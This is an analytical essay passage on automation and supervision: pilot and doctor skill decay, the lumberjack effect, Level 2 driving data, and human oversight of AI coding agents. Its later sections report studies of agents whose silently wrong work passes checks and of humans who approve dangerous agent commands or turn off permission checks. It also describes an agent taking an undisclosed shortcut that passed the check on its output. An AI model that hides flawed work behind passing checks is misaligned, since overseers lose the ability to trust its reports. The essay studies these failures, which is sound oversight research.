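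AI help can also worsen performance on things people have already learned. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers randomly gave 191 of 354 people an assistant for some fraction problems and then took it away. These people did worse on the remaining problems and were more likely to give up. Few adults would forget fractions during one short experiment, so the result probably has more to do with effort than with lost skill, and the same may be true of the Polish doctors.

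Much less is known about whether the skill of judging work fades. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a proposal for testing this ability, describes a study that followed people for several weeks. They judged items more accurately with AI help, but their accuracy before receiving help didn't detectably improve from one session to the next. Their accuracy on new items straight after using the AI declined over the weeks. These results are a warning sign, but they are far from showing that experienced reviewers lose their judgement.

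Evidence from aviation is somewhat reassuring about the second generation. Haslbeck and colleagues tested first officers who flew highly automated aircraft and had left flight school only about five years earlier. These first officers flew by hand better than the older captains. But flight schools teach people to fly by hand before they teach them to manage automation, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings might not hold if schools cut back this manual training.

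Learning with a machine doesn't always harm skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better when working independently than those who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could explain the difference. The software also marked growths on a screen while the trainee handled the camera, whereas a coding agent can do the whole task.

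### Is the old skill still needed?

Losing a skill matters only if someone still has to use it. In *Maintaining basic skills while managing change*, McKenney, an airline captain who helped lead the PARC/CAST working group, notes that abilities once thought typical of pilots now count as "basic or reversionary". Navigating by radio beacons is an example. Airline pilots will rarely have to do it without a computer, so the navigation errors that Casner and colleagues recorded may have little bearing on safety on ordinary flights. But pilots need to keep track of where the aircraft is and what comes next, whatever equipment they use.

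In the other professions too, a fall in unaided performance is only a rough guide to how well someone will supervise. If a hospital always has its detection software on, it may not matter much that its doctors find fewer adenomas without it, unless they also become worse at finding the ones the software misses. Programmers may rarely need to write routine code by hand, but as long as they are responsible for approving an agent's code, they have to be able to tell when it is wrong.

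### Do the remedies work?

Regulators have mostly responded by encouraging pilots to fly by hand more often. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked airlines to promote manual flying in suitable conditions, and its European counterpart issued similar advice. The FAA's fuller guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), treats hand-flying, managing the automation and monitoring as parts of one job. It recommends that airlines train pilots in all three and give them opportunities to fly by hand.

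This guidance is advisory, but US training rules require airline pilots to practise some tasks by hand in a simulator, including flying with unreliable airspeed readings and recovering from a full stall. To stay current, they must also make three take-offs and landings every 90 days. That rule doesn't specify how much of each approach they must fly by hand, so a pilot can meet it with very little manual flying.

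There is little direct evidence that extra practice restores performance. Ebbatson's results fit the idea but can't prove it. The pilots Haslbeck and colleagues tested all had four simulator sessions a year, yet a quarter of the captains still strayed outside the licence limits. This suggests that the number of sessions matters less than what pilots do in them. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) cites military evidence that simple refresher exercises often fail to rebuild skills such as operating a tank's missile launcher.

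Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on. This let them follow the bars on the display instead of working out from the instruments what the aircraft needed. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep a pilot's reading of the instruments sharp, and recommend at least some practice without the flight director.

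Practising manual flying with passengers on board has its own risks. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to fly a manual approach to Nottingham East Midlands in fairly good weather. They forgot to select a setting, so the flight director never showed a command to descend, and they ended up slightly too high. They had enough distance left to correct this, but the pilot let the speed fall too far, landed heavily and struck the tail on the runway. Investigators identified inadequate manual flying skill as a significant factor. Pilots who are badly out of practice should probably start in a simulator.

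Diagnosis is harder to practise, because pilots rehearsing an emergency usually already know what has gone wrong. Seven of the 16 pilots in the 747 study said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training. They did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suspect such training covers only a few familiar failures, which would fit the results of the surprise experiments.

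Varied, unannounced faults, like those in Landman and colleagues' training experiment, would be better practice. This needn't be expensive, because pilots can practise much of the reasoning on an ordinary computer. Hand-flying is still worth practising, but the guidance puts much of its emphasis there, even though hand-flying held up best in the 747 study.

### How much practice is enough?

An airline could run a randomised trial to test whether pilots' skills fade when automation does the flying. It would assign long-haul pilots to fly zero, two, four or eight extra raw-instrument approaches a month, in a simulator where necessary. Half of each group would also get a short monthly session of unfamiliar faults. After a year, all the pilots would face the same set of surprise failures, and examiners who didn't know the pilots' groups would score handling and diagnosis separately.

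The airline would need about 400 pilots, 100 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups. The test would take a lot of simulator time, but Haslbeck and colleagues have shown that an airline can select pilots at random and roster them for a test. Enough practice would be the smallest amount that keeps nearly all pilots within the licence limits, provided that more approaches bring little further benefit. If extra approaches improved handling but not diagnosis, airlines would know to spend more of their training time on unfamiliar faults.

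Researchers could show the same recorded examinations to doctors who had worked with AI for a year and doctors who had worked without it, so that changes in the patients wouldn't affect the comparison. A company could randomly assign some new programmers to write part of their code by hand for six months, then ask all the new programmers to review code changes containing planted bugs. If those who had always used AI found just as many bugs, they could probably do without the manual practice, at least for reviewing code.

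## Does more reliable automation make the remaining failures worse?

A driver who has learned to trust the car, or a pilot who rarely flies by hand, may handle a failure worse than someone whose machine needs more help. The *takeover claim*, that people take over less well as automation improves, needs separate evidence from the *harm claim*, that total harm therefore rises. The takeover claim can be true while the harm claim is false, because people also have to take over less often as automation improves.

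### How the sums work

Suppose a system fails 10 times in 1,000 hours of use and its supervisor misses 5% of the failures, or 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per 1,000 hours. Engineers then improve the system until it fails only once in 1,000 hours. The supervisor relaxes and now misses 30% of failures, or 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 per 1,000 hours. Each failure is six times as likely to get past the supervisor, but the number of missed failures has fallen by 40%.

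To cancel out the improvement, the supervisor would have to miss 50% of failures, the value of *m* at which 1 × *m* = 0.5. In general, if failures become *k* times rarer, the miss rate that cancels out the improvement is *k* times the old one. A supervisor who used to miss 5% of failures would therefore have to miss all of them to cancel out a 20-fold improvement, and could not cancel out a larger one.

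Small improvements in reliability are riskier than large ones. If failures only halve, from ten to five, a supervisor who misses 10% of them lets through as many as before, and the miss rate could easily rise to that level. This gives some support to Wiener and Curry's suspicion that moderately reliable systems might be the most dangerous.

So far the sums treat every missed failure as equally harmful. If the remaining failures do more damage, the result can reverse:

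| | Old system | Improved system | Improved system, failures twice as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 hours | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Share missed | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| Missed failures | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Harm per missed failure | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total harm | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The benefit disappears if each missed failure does 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, times as much harm as before. A car has 1.69 times as much kinetic energy at 130 km/h as at 100 km/h, so if harm rises in proportion to energy, letting people use the improved system at the higher speed would be enough to cancel the benefit.

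Removing only minor failures could increase the total harm if those failures were keeping the supervisor alert. Suppose that nine of the old system's ten failures per 1,000 hours would each do 1 unit of harm if missed, and the tenth would do 11. A supervisor who misses 5% of them allows 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit of harm per 1,000 hours. If engineers fix the nine minor failures and the supervisor then misses 30% of the serious ones, the harm rises to 0.3 × 11 = 3.3 units.

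A rise in average severity does not by itself show that anything has become more dangerous. *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, reports that most crash avoidance features raised the average cost of a claim. Damaged sensors are expensive to replace, and the features mainly prevent low-speed crashes, which removes cheap claims from the average. But overall losses, which are the number of claims multiplied by their average cost, fell for every feature and combination except traffic sign recognition.

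Those results draw on HLDI (2025), an analysis of Mazdas. In August 2026 Matt Moore of IIHS-HLDI made the same argument about cars with such sensors in general, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS-HLDI's Moore Says Crash Avoidance Systems Lower Overall Losses* (2026). The figures show that the remaining failures can look worse on average while total losses fall, but they don't show how supervisors behave, because these features mostly assist someone who is already driving.

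### Evidence that takeovers get worse

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether keeping some control helps people cope when automation fails. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. Some people made the decisions alone, some shared them with the program, and some left them entirely to the program. After the program failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide. Those who had shared the decisions generally understood it better than those who had left them all to the program. Perceived workload did not differ measurably, so overwork is an unlikely explanation. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from actively working through a problem to passively watching the program's solution.

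They varied the *degree of automation*, or how much of the job the machine does. Reliability is how rarely it fails. A pocket calculator does a small part of a job and almost never fails, while an experimental robotaxi may do the whole job and fail every day. Degree and reliability often rise together in real products, because companies hand over more of a job as the machine gets better at it, but an experiment on one is only indirect evidence about the other.

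In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments on the degree of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment and correlated the rankings. The correlation can range from −1 to +1, and a value of −1 for performance would mean that performance was worse at each higher degree of automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
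| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Someone out of the loop lacks *situation awareness*, a grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The researchers call the overall pattern the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying "the higher the tree, the harder it falls", as Wickens (2021) words it in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*.

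The pattern seemed strongest when automation went from interpreting information to choosing what to do about it, as when hospital software selects a treatment instead of suggesting a diagnosis. Six experiments crossed this boundary. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but it is based on only the two experiments that measured such performance.

The wider result is also weaker than it appears in the table. Only five of the nine experiments found that people performed worse after a breakdown when they had been using more automation. Most experiments used students, and only three used experts. The automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand, so the results are better evidence of how well people take over than of whether they notice a silent failure.

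A more basic problem with using these results to estimate harm is that few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked conditions by which differences were statistically significant. A correlation between rankings shows how consistently performance gets worse, but not by how much. The harm claim depends on whether people go from missing 5% of failures to missing 6% or 60%, and the correlation can't distinguish between the two.

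The hazard-clip experiments in the NTSB's BlueCruise report come closer to measuring the effect of reliability itself. After a brief look, younger viewers misjudged about 20% of clips when half contained a hazard. When only one clip in a hundred did, viewers missed 57% of the hazards. If we treat the 20% as a rough miss rate, viewers shown 1,000 clips would miss about 100 of 500 hazards in the first case and about six of ten in the second. They would be nearly three times as likely to miss each hazard in the second case, but would miss far fewer in total because hazards were 50 times rarer.

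This comparison is rough because wrong judgements can include seeing a hazard that isn't there. Failures of a good driver-assistance system are also rarer than one clip in a hundred, and nobody knows how much further the miss rate rises as failures become rarer.

### The nuclear control room

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex workplaces at all. In an earlier exchange with the researcher David Kaber, they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that nobody can predict a complex system's behavior from its parts. They therefore think designers should derive principles from studies of real complex work instead of extrapolating from laboratory tasks.

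Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the effect realistically, with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. The crews carried out procedures either manually or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. At some point a valve failed to close.

Crews had better situation awareness with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. More automation made no measurable difference to their workload or how well they handled the failure. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex ones.

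Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, welcomed a study with real operators and conceded that their own analysis had included few of them. But they made five objections:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system kept working. A proper test would have made the system suggest a wrong step or stop altogether.
- The measure of awareness covered which readings were important, rather than what they currently showed. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
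- The crews themselves reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.
- With eight crews in each arrangement of the test conditions, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether gains there came at the expense of performance after a failure.

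The objection about the valve is the most serious, because a valve fault doesn't test how crews cope with a failure of the automation. It is like testing whether drivers can cope with a cruise control failure by bursting a tyre while the cruise control still works. The result is still useful to people who run power plants, where equipment failures matter as much as software failures. Knowing better which readings are important could also help a crew find a fault.

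The study found no effect, but it may also have been too small to detect one. If eight crews each worked under two conditions, a difference would have had to be very large, about 1.2 standard deviations, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Larger studies are difficult. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, points out that real operators can take many different paths to a successful outcome, which makes controlled comparisons hard.

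In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five objections and kept their conclusion. They also accused their critics of misrepresenting part of the study. In 2024 they published a classification of the ways automation fails, which drew fifteen commentaries. One commentator dismissed the nuclear result because of the study's methods. Another suggested using Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly data favour "no effect", whereas a conventional test may find nothing because the study was too small.

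Studies of novices doing simple tasks give reasonable support for the lumberjack effect, and the slow reactions of supervising drivers are consistent with it. For trained crews in complex workplaces, one study that found no effect isn't enough to rule it out, but defenders of the effect have not yet demonstrated it there either. Designers who cite it as an established law of automation go well beyond the evidence.

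### Do Level 2 cars crash less?

Data from real crashes reflect how often failures happen, how well people respond and how much damage results, so they are better evidence on the harm claim than any laboratory test. The comparison also has to include manual driving, because a system with 0.3 missed failures per 1,000 hours may be better than its predecessor and still worse than an ordinary driver.

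Cars with Level 2 automation usually also have forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which work whether or not the Level 2 system is on. Researchers therefore have to find out whether Level 2 prevents any crashes beyond those. IIHS (2024) describes two sets of studies of the same Nissans and BMWs. HLDI's used insurance claims for damage to other people's vehicles:

| Cars | Warning and emergency braking | With adaptive cruise control as well | With Level 2 as well |
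|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, 2017–19 | 8% fewer claims | No further benefit | No further benefit |
| BMW and Mini, 2013–17 | 13% fewer claims | 25% fewer claims | No significant further benefit |

The claims data don't show what kind of road a crash happened on or whether the Level 2 system was switched on. Most claims come from low-speed bumps, when the system was probably off. Suppose only 5% of claims come from driving with the system on. If the system halved those claims, total claims would fall by 2.5%, and if it doubled them, the total would rise by 5%. HLDI's finding therefore doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or moderate harm while the system is in use.

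Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, dealt with part of this problem by using police reports from 17 US states, which do show the type of road. She counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes, the kinds that Level 2 might prevent. For the BMWs she could examine only lane departures, because those with Level 2 also had a better braking system, and she found no significant benefit. The Nissans with ProPILOT Assist, the company's Level 2 system, seemed to do much better:

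| Nissans with ProPILOT, compared with | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking alone, rear-end crashes | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane-departure prevention alone, lane-departure crashes | 25% lower | 31% lower |

But the advantage was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers would rarely switch the system on. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only when there is another vehicle to follow. So something else about these cars or their owners must explain much of the difference.

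Cars with ProPILOT had a 43% lower lane-departure rate on motorways in the dark. Cicchino suspected that headlights contributed to this, because these cars were more likely to have good ones. In IIHS research, cars with acceptable headlights had about 15% fewer single-vehicle crashes at night than cars with poor ones, so headlights probably explain only part of the gap. People who pay for the more expensive version of a car may also drive more carefully.

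The smaller advantage on motorways does not show that ProPILOT did harm there, because headlights and careful driving may not matter equally on both kinds of road. Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that Level 2 automation prevents crashes. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, compares Level 2 automation to "power windows or heated seats".

The cars in these studies are now seven to thirteen years old, but the largest later study found little sign that newer systems are better. PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers share data with the US government. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. One part compares lane-keeping assistance, which steers a drifting car back, with and without lane centring, the continuous steering that Level 2 systems use. Adding lane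 centring made little difference. Cars with lane-keeping assistance alone had 5.3% fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road, and cars with both had 4.4% fewer. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reductions were 9.2% and 10.6%.

By contrast, automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by 49%, with newer generations cutting them by 53% and older ones by 44%. The benefit grew as the technology improved, so drivers evidently did not become careless enough to cancel it. However, drivers don't have to supervise emergency braking, and most seldom notice it working.

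PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with emergency braking made up an unusually large share of rear-end crashes on curves, on snow or ice, and among older drivers. Cars with lane centring and the other lane features were overrepresented in crashes where drivers aged 65 or over left the road. This is roughly what one would expect if the systems prevent the straightforward crashes and leave the difficult ones. It does not show that the difficult crashes have become more frequent or more severe, and PARTS had no data on whether any system was on.

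Some evidence is more favourable to Level 2. LeBlanc and colleagues found in 2023 that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise, General Motors' Level 2 system, than when driving by hand or with adaptive cruise control. But drivers choose when to turn Super Cruise on, and they may choose the easiest stretches of road. Hard braking is also ambiguous as a measure, because a driver who never reacts to a hazard doesn't brake hard either.

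Nobody inside a Waymo robotaxi can catch a failure, so in the terms of the earlier example, the passengers' miss rate is 100%. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) nevertheless found in *Rise of the machines* that the driverless cars were in 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, per mile, than human drivers in the same areas and years. They ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often. Teoh and colleagues had to judge from written descriptions which of the robotaxis' incidents a reasonable person would have reported, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is large. A machine can therefore be good enough to reduce crashes without a supervisor. These results don't show whether a Level 2 car on a motorway is anywhere near that good.

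Aviation's record is harder to interpret. Strauch describes a fall in major US airline accidents as cockpits became more automated, but training and other equipment also improved over that period, so the fall doesn't show what effect automation had.

### Measuring misses and harm

To test the takeover claim, researchers would have to vary reliability and keep everything else the same. The main obstacle is time, because someone who drives for an hour a day would take almost three years to encounter a failure that happens once every 1,000 hours. It would be more practical to give some drivers cars that make small, harmless errors every day, such as drifting slightly within the lane, and give other drivers cars that make them once a month. After six months, all the drivers would face the same surprise failure on a closed track.

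If one group missed 5% of failures and the other 30%, about 36 drivers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would need about 435 in each group to distinguish 5% from 10%, a doubling that would cancel the benefit of halving the number of failures. Nuclear researchers could run a similar test by having the procedure system itself suggest a wrong step, preferably with crews from several plants.

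Testing whether Level 2 automation causes harm requires a trial on public roads. A carmaker could offer Level 2 free for a year to a random half of the owners whose cars can run it, and switch it off for the rest. Both groups would have the same headlights and emergency braking, and random assignment would make them similar in how carefully they drive. Researchers should count every crash, including those with the system off, because drivers might switch it off just before a crash or become worse at driving by hand.

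Detecting a 10% difference would take about 1,500 crashes in each group. If these cars have one police-reported crash per million motorway miles, and each drives 5,000 motorway miles a year, the study would need about 300,000 cars in each group for a year, which a large manufacturer could manage.

Severity would still be hard to measure. Judging by the national totals that PARTS gives, the United States has roughly one road death for every 150 police-reported crashes, so 1,500 crashes might include only about ten deaths. Researchers would have to compare injuries and impact speeds instead of deaths, and would need cars that record their speed at impact.

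## How well do people supervise AI agents?

Bainbridge's argument depends a good deal on boredom and haste in a control room, so it may not carry over to AI agents, whose supervisors can often read the work twice, run it, or ask a colleague to look. Researchers have only recently begun to test it on agents, and the evidence is much better for some of her premises than for others:

| Step in Bainbridge's argument | Applied to AI agents | Direct evidence so far |
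|---|---|---|
| P7: attention fails when little happens | People approve commands less carefully after dozens of harmless ones | Supported by one large company study |
| P8: automation can hide a fault | An agent's work passes every test and is still wrong | Supported by cases, frequency unknown |
| P4: working knowledge comes from use | People who program better catch more errors | Weakly supported |
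| P5: a current picture takes time to build | Reviewers struggle with code they didn't write | Interviews only |
| P3: unused skill fades | People who stop programming get worse at reviewing | Untested |
| C4: nobody can check the machine in real time | Reviewers can't judge an agent's work | Too strong for short tasks, untested for work beyond the reviewer's ability |

### An experiment with hidden bugs

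The most direct test is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people supervised a coding agent on six short Python programming tasks, such as merging class timetables or adding up members' charges. For each task, participants read a list of requirements and asked the agent to write the code, which it did by editing the file directly. They could then read or change the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. Before submitting the code, they had to get it through automatic checks, which the researchers had told them covered only basic functionality.

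The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a silent defect that passed the checks, and one with a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Between rounds, participants saw the results for their first three solutions. The order of the conditions varied from person to person, but each person had the same order in both rounds.

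The silent defects were ordinary programming mistakes. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds, so a member who had paid 40 dollars and got 40 back still showed a total of 40. In the timetable task, the code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing defect, and one of 12 fixed the timetable defect.

Overall, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. (The 72nd is missing because one person did nothing on the last task.) In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence hardly varied with the outcome. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

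The participants were between 19 and 35 years old, with an average age of 25. Only seven called themselves advanced programmers, so the group probably resembles students and junior developers more than the senior engineers who approve important changes. They had little to lose, and one said afterwards that the tasks felt low stakes. But the experiment made supervision easier than it is at work in one way, because two of every three solutions were faulty, and people generally find faults more easily when faults are common.

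The experiment also had no group that wrote the code themselves, or that reviewed the same code believing a colleague had written it. It shows that people miss an agent's bugs and feel sure of the result, but without those comparisons it can't show that working with an agent made them worse at finding bugs.

### Attention: approving, watching and waking up

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless supervision, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous.

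Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people were reading the requests. The testers worked on code in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognisably dangerous.

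The decline over the session fits P7, but the low starting point matters more. People in Mackworth's clock test still caught about 72% of the signals after an hour and a half. Most of these testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few requests, so tiredness can't be the main explanation. They may have learned long before the study that such requests are nearly always harmless. They were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so an accident wouldn't have harmed them.

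Each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click through requests quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth, which would explain part of the decline. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most human approvals with its classifier. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people tire of confirming things. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's other safety claims, particularly those about resisting malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

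Many users have stopped approving commands one by one. By Anthropic's count, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

People could watch the agent work instead, but they seldom do. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Most did not deliberately follow the agent's reasoning while it worked. They noticed trouble indirectly, for example when a run took unusually long, and some found it easier to stop the agent and start again than to correct it midway. They also gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. Almost nothing is therefore known about how long a person can usefully watch an agent, the task closest to the control-room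 monitoring Bainbridge described.

A visible failure made no difference, on average, to how well participants caught silent defects, although Dissanayake and colleagues had expected it to make them check more carefully. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. One success may have been enough to restore their trust. The researchers found a similar result after adjusting for task difficulty, and they call it suggestive.

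There are several reasons to be more doubtful than that:

- The 11 cases come from just six people.
- The two groups add up to 13 fixed defects, but 40% of 35 is 14. If the missing one belongs in the smaller group, the comparison is 12 of 24 against 2 of 11. Even if every task counted as independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.
- If alertness simply wore off, people should have gone back to fixing about 39% of defects, as they did before the failure. Fading alertness doesn't explain a fall to 9%.

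There is also no good evidence that the visible failure helped. Distinguishing a true rate of 39% from one of 50% would take more than 300 tasks in each group, but the study had only 36 and 24.

Feedback on past work looks more promising. After participants saw their results from the first round, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Mackworth's observers also did better when he told them which signals they had missed. But by the second round, participants had also had more practice, and some had begun to suspect traps. No group went through both rounds without feedback, so the effect of feedback remains uncertain.

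### Understanding: knowing programming and knowing agents

If Bainbridge was right that working knowledge comes only from use, people who can do the work will supervise better than people who have spent a long time watching the machine do it. In the experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom used them.

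The first result is uncertain. The correlation between programming skill and defects fixed was 0.34, but with 36 people the true value could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.6. Participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners. The second result is even less certain, because a study of this size would miss a correlation of 0.3 more than half the time. Experience with agents may help a little, or help only with the kinds of mistakes that real agents make often.

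Still, the combination makes sense. Someone who delegates every day learns how to phrase requests and which tasks usually work, but finding the timetable defect requires the habit of asking what happens when two times are equal. Programmers acquire that habit by making the mistake themselves, so any loss of programming skill among AI users would also be a problem for supervision.

The supervisor also needs to know the particular program the agent is working on. In the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer said of an agent's code that "my understanding of it is very surface level", and once spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Others complained that they had to review everything again after each fix they requested, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. The person who writes a program has a picture of it in mind, which is close to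 what Bainbridge called working storage. A reviewer has to build that picture from scratch after every revision.

One developer compared reviewing an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting, a comparison that applies equally to a colleague's code. The main difference may be volume. A colleague might write a few hundred lines in a day and be able to explain them a week later, while an agent can write that many in minutes. Researchers have not measured how long it takes people to understand an agent's work adequately, or how often they approve it before they do.

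Some developers approve work in areas they hardly know. One shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", and it worked. But reviewing every line is much less useful when the reviewer wouldn't recognise a typical mistake in that language. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

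These interviews show what some people do but not how common it is. The researchers chose heavy users, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Agents have also changed a lot since the summer of 2025.

### Checking: finding the test that would fail

For a reviewer with plenty of time, Bainbridge's claim that nobody can check a better decision-maker holds only if the person can't tell good work from bad. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did with each silent defect, which shows where the checking failed in the 43 cases that ended badly:

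| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect and didn't realise what it meant | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks. Most failures happened because the participant never ran a test that could have revealed the problem. In billing, for example, testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. In the 35 cases where participants did produce revealing evidence, they recognised the defect 30 times.

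People could usually judge the agent's work once they had the right test in front of them, which counts against the strongest reading of Bainbridge's claim, at least for short programs. They struggled to imagine what might be wrong when nothing looked wrong. The categories are somewhat approximate because the researchers assigned them by reading participants' messages and test runs. A second researcher, who judged a sample of about a quarter of that material, agreed 75% of the time.

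Participants wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded their pulse, but neither measure reliably distinguished people who fixed the defect from people who missed it. Those who fixed it took nearly twice as long on the task, an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8, though they spent some of that time on the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62% against 43%, presumably because they were reading and thinking. A company that judged its reviewers by their activity could easily reward the ones who miss defects.

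Developers at work rely on similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four:

- treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct
- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it then did
- skimming the code, the agent's explanations or its summary for anything odd
- trusting the agent when the subject is unfamiliar.

Relying on tests is reasonable if the tests are good. One developer argued that with complete tests, nobody would need to look at the code. But writing complete tests means thinking of everything that could go wrong, which is where most participants in the experiment failed. If the agent also writes the tests, it may leave out the same case it overlooked in the code.

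The second shortcut fails when an agent departs from its plan and still gets a plausible answer. Passi and Singh's July 2026 report, *The Oversight Fallacy*, describes a case from a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents do routine research. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those results, but it used one fly to represent the whole group.

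By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed. If five flies move at 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 millimetres per second, the average is 12, so an agent that picks the middle fly gets the right answer and one that picks the fastest is 50% too high. The agent's final numbers fell within the permitted margin, and it would have passed if the scientists had looked only at its output. They found the shortcut only when they reconstructed the agent's work step by step.

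In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong earlier. Looking at the plot takes a few seconds and requires knowing how flies walk, not how the agent's program works, so someone who couldn't reproduce the result could still check it.

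But some errors survive it. Of the programming languages Python and MATLAB, Python numbers video frames from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between the two without adjusting for this attaches every label to the wrong frame. The program runs without an error message, and the legs on the plot still alternate.

Passi and Singh show that silent failures happen in real scientific work, but a few cases can't show how often. The laboratory's staff were looking for agents' mistakes and examined the records after each run. A scientist who just wanted the result might have accepted the one-fly answer. Passi also worked on the developer interviews, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

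### When it makes sense to check less

Moray's objection to the word "complacency" applies here too, because the right amount of checking depends on the effort it takes and the damage it prevents. Suppose an agent gets one change in 20 wrong, and a careful ten-minute review would catch 80% of the errors. Reviewing 100 changes would take 1,000 minutes and catch four errors, which is 250 minutes per error caught. The reviews are well worth doing if an error would take a week to fix later or couldn't be fixed at all, but they waste time if it would take only an hour.

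If reviewers catch only 39% of the errors, as in the experiment, they spend more than eight hours reviewing for each error they catch. That makes it easier to justify checking less, even though the work is no safer.

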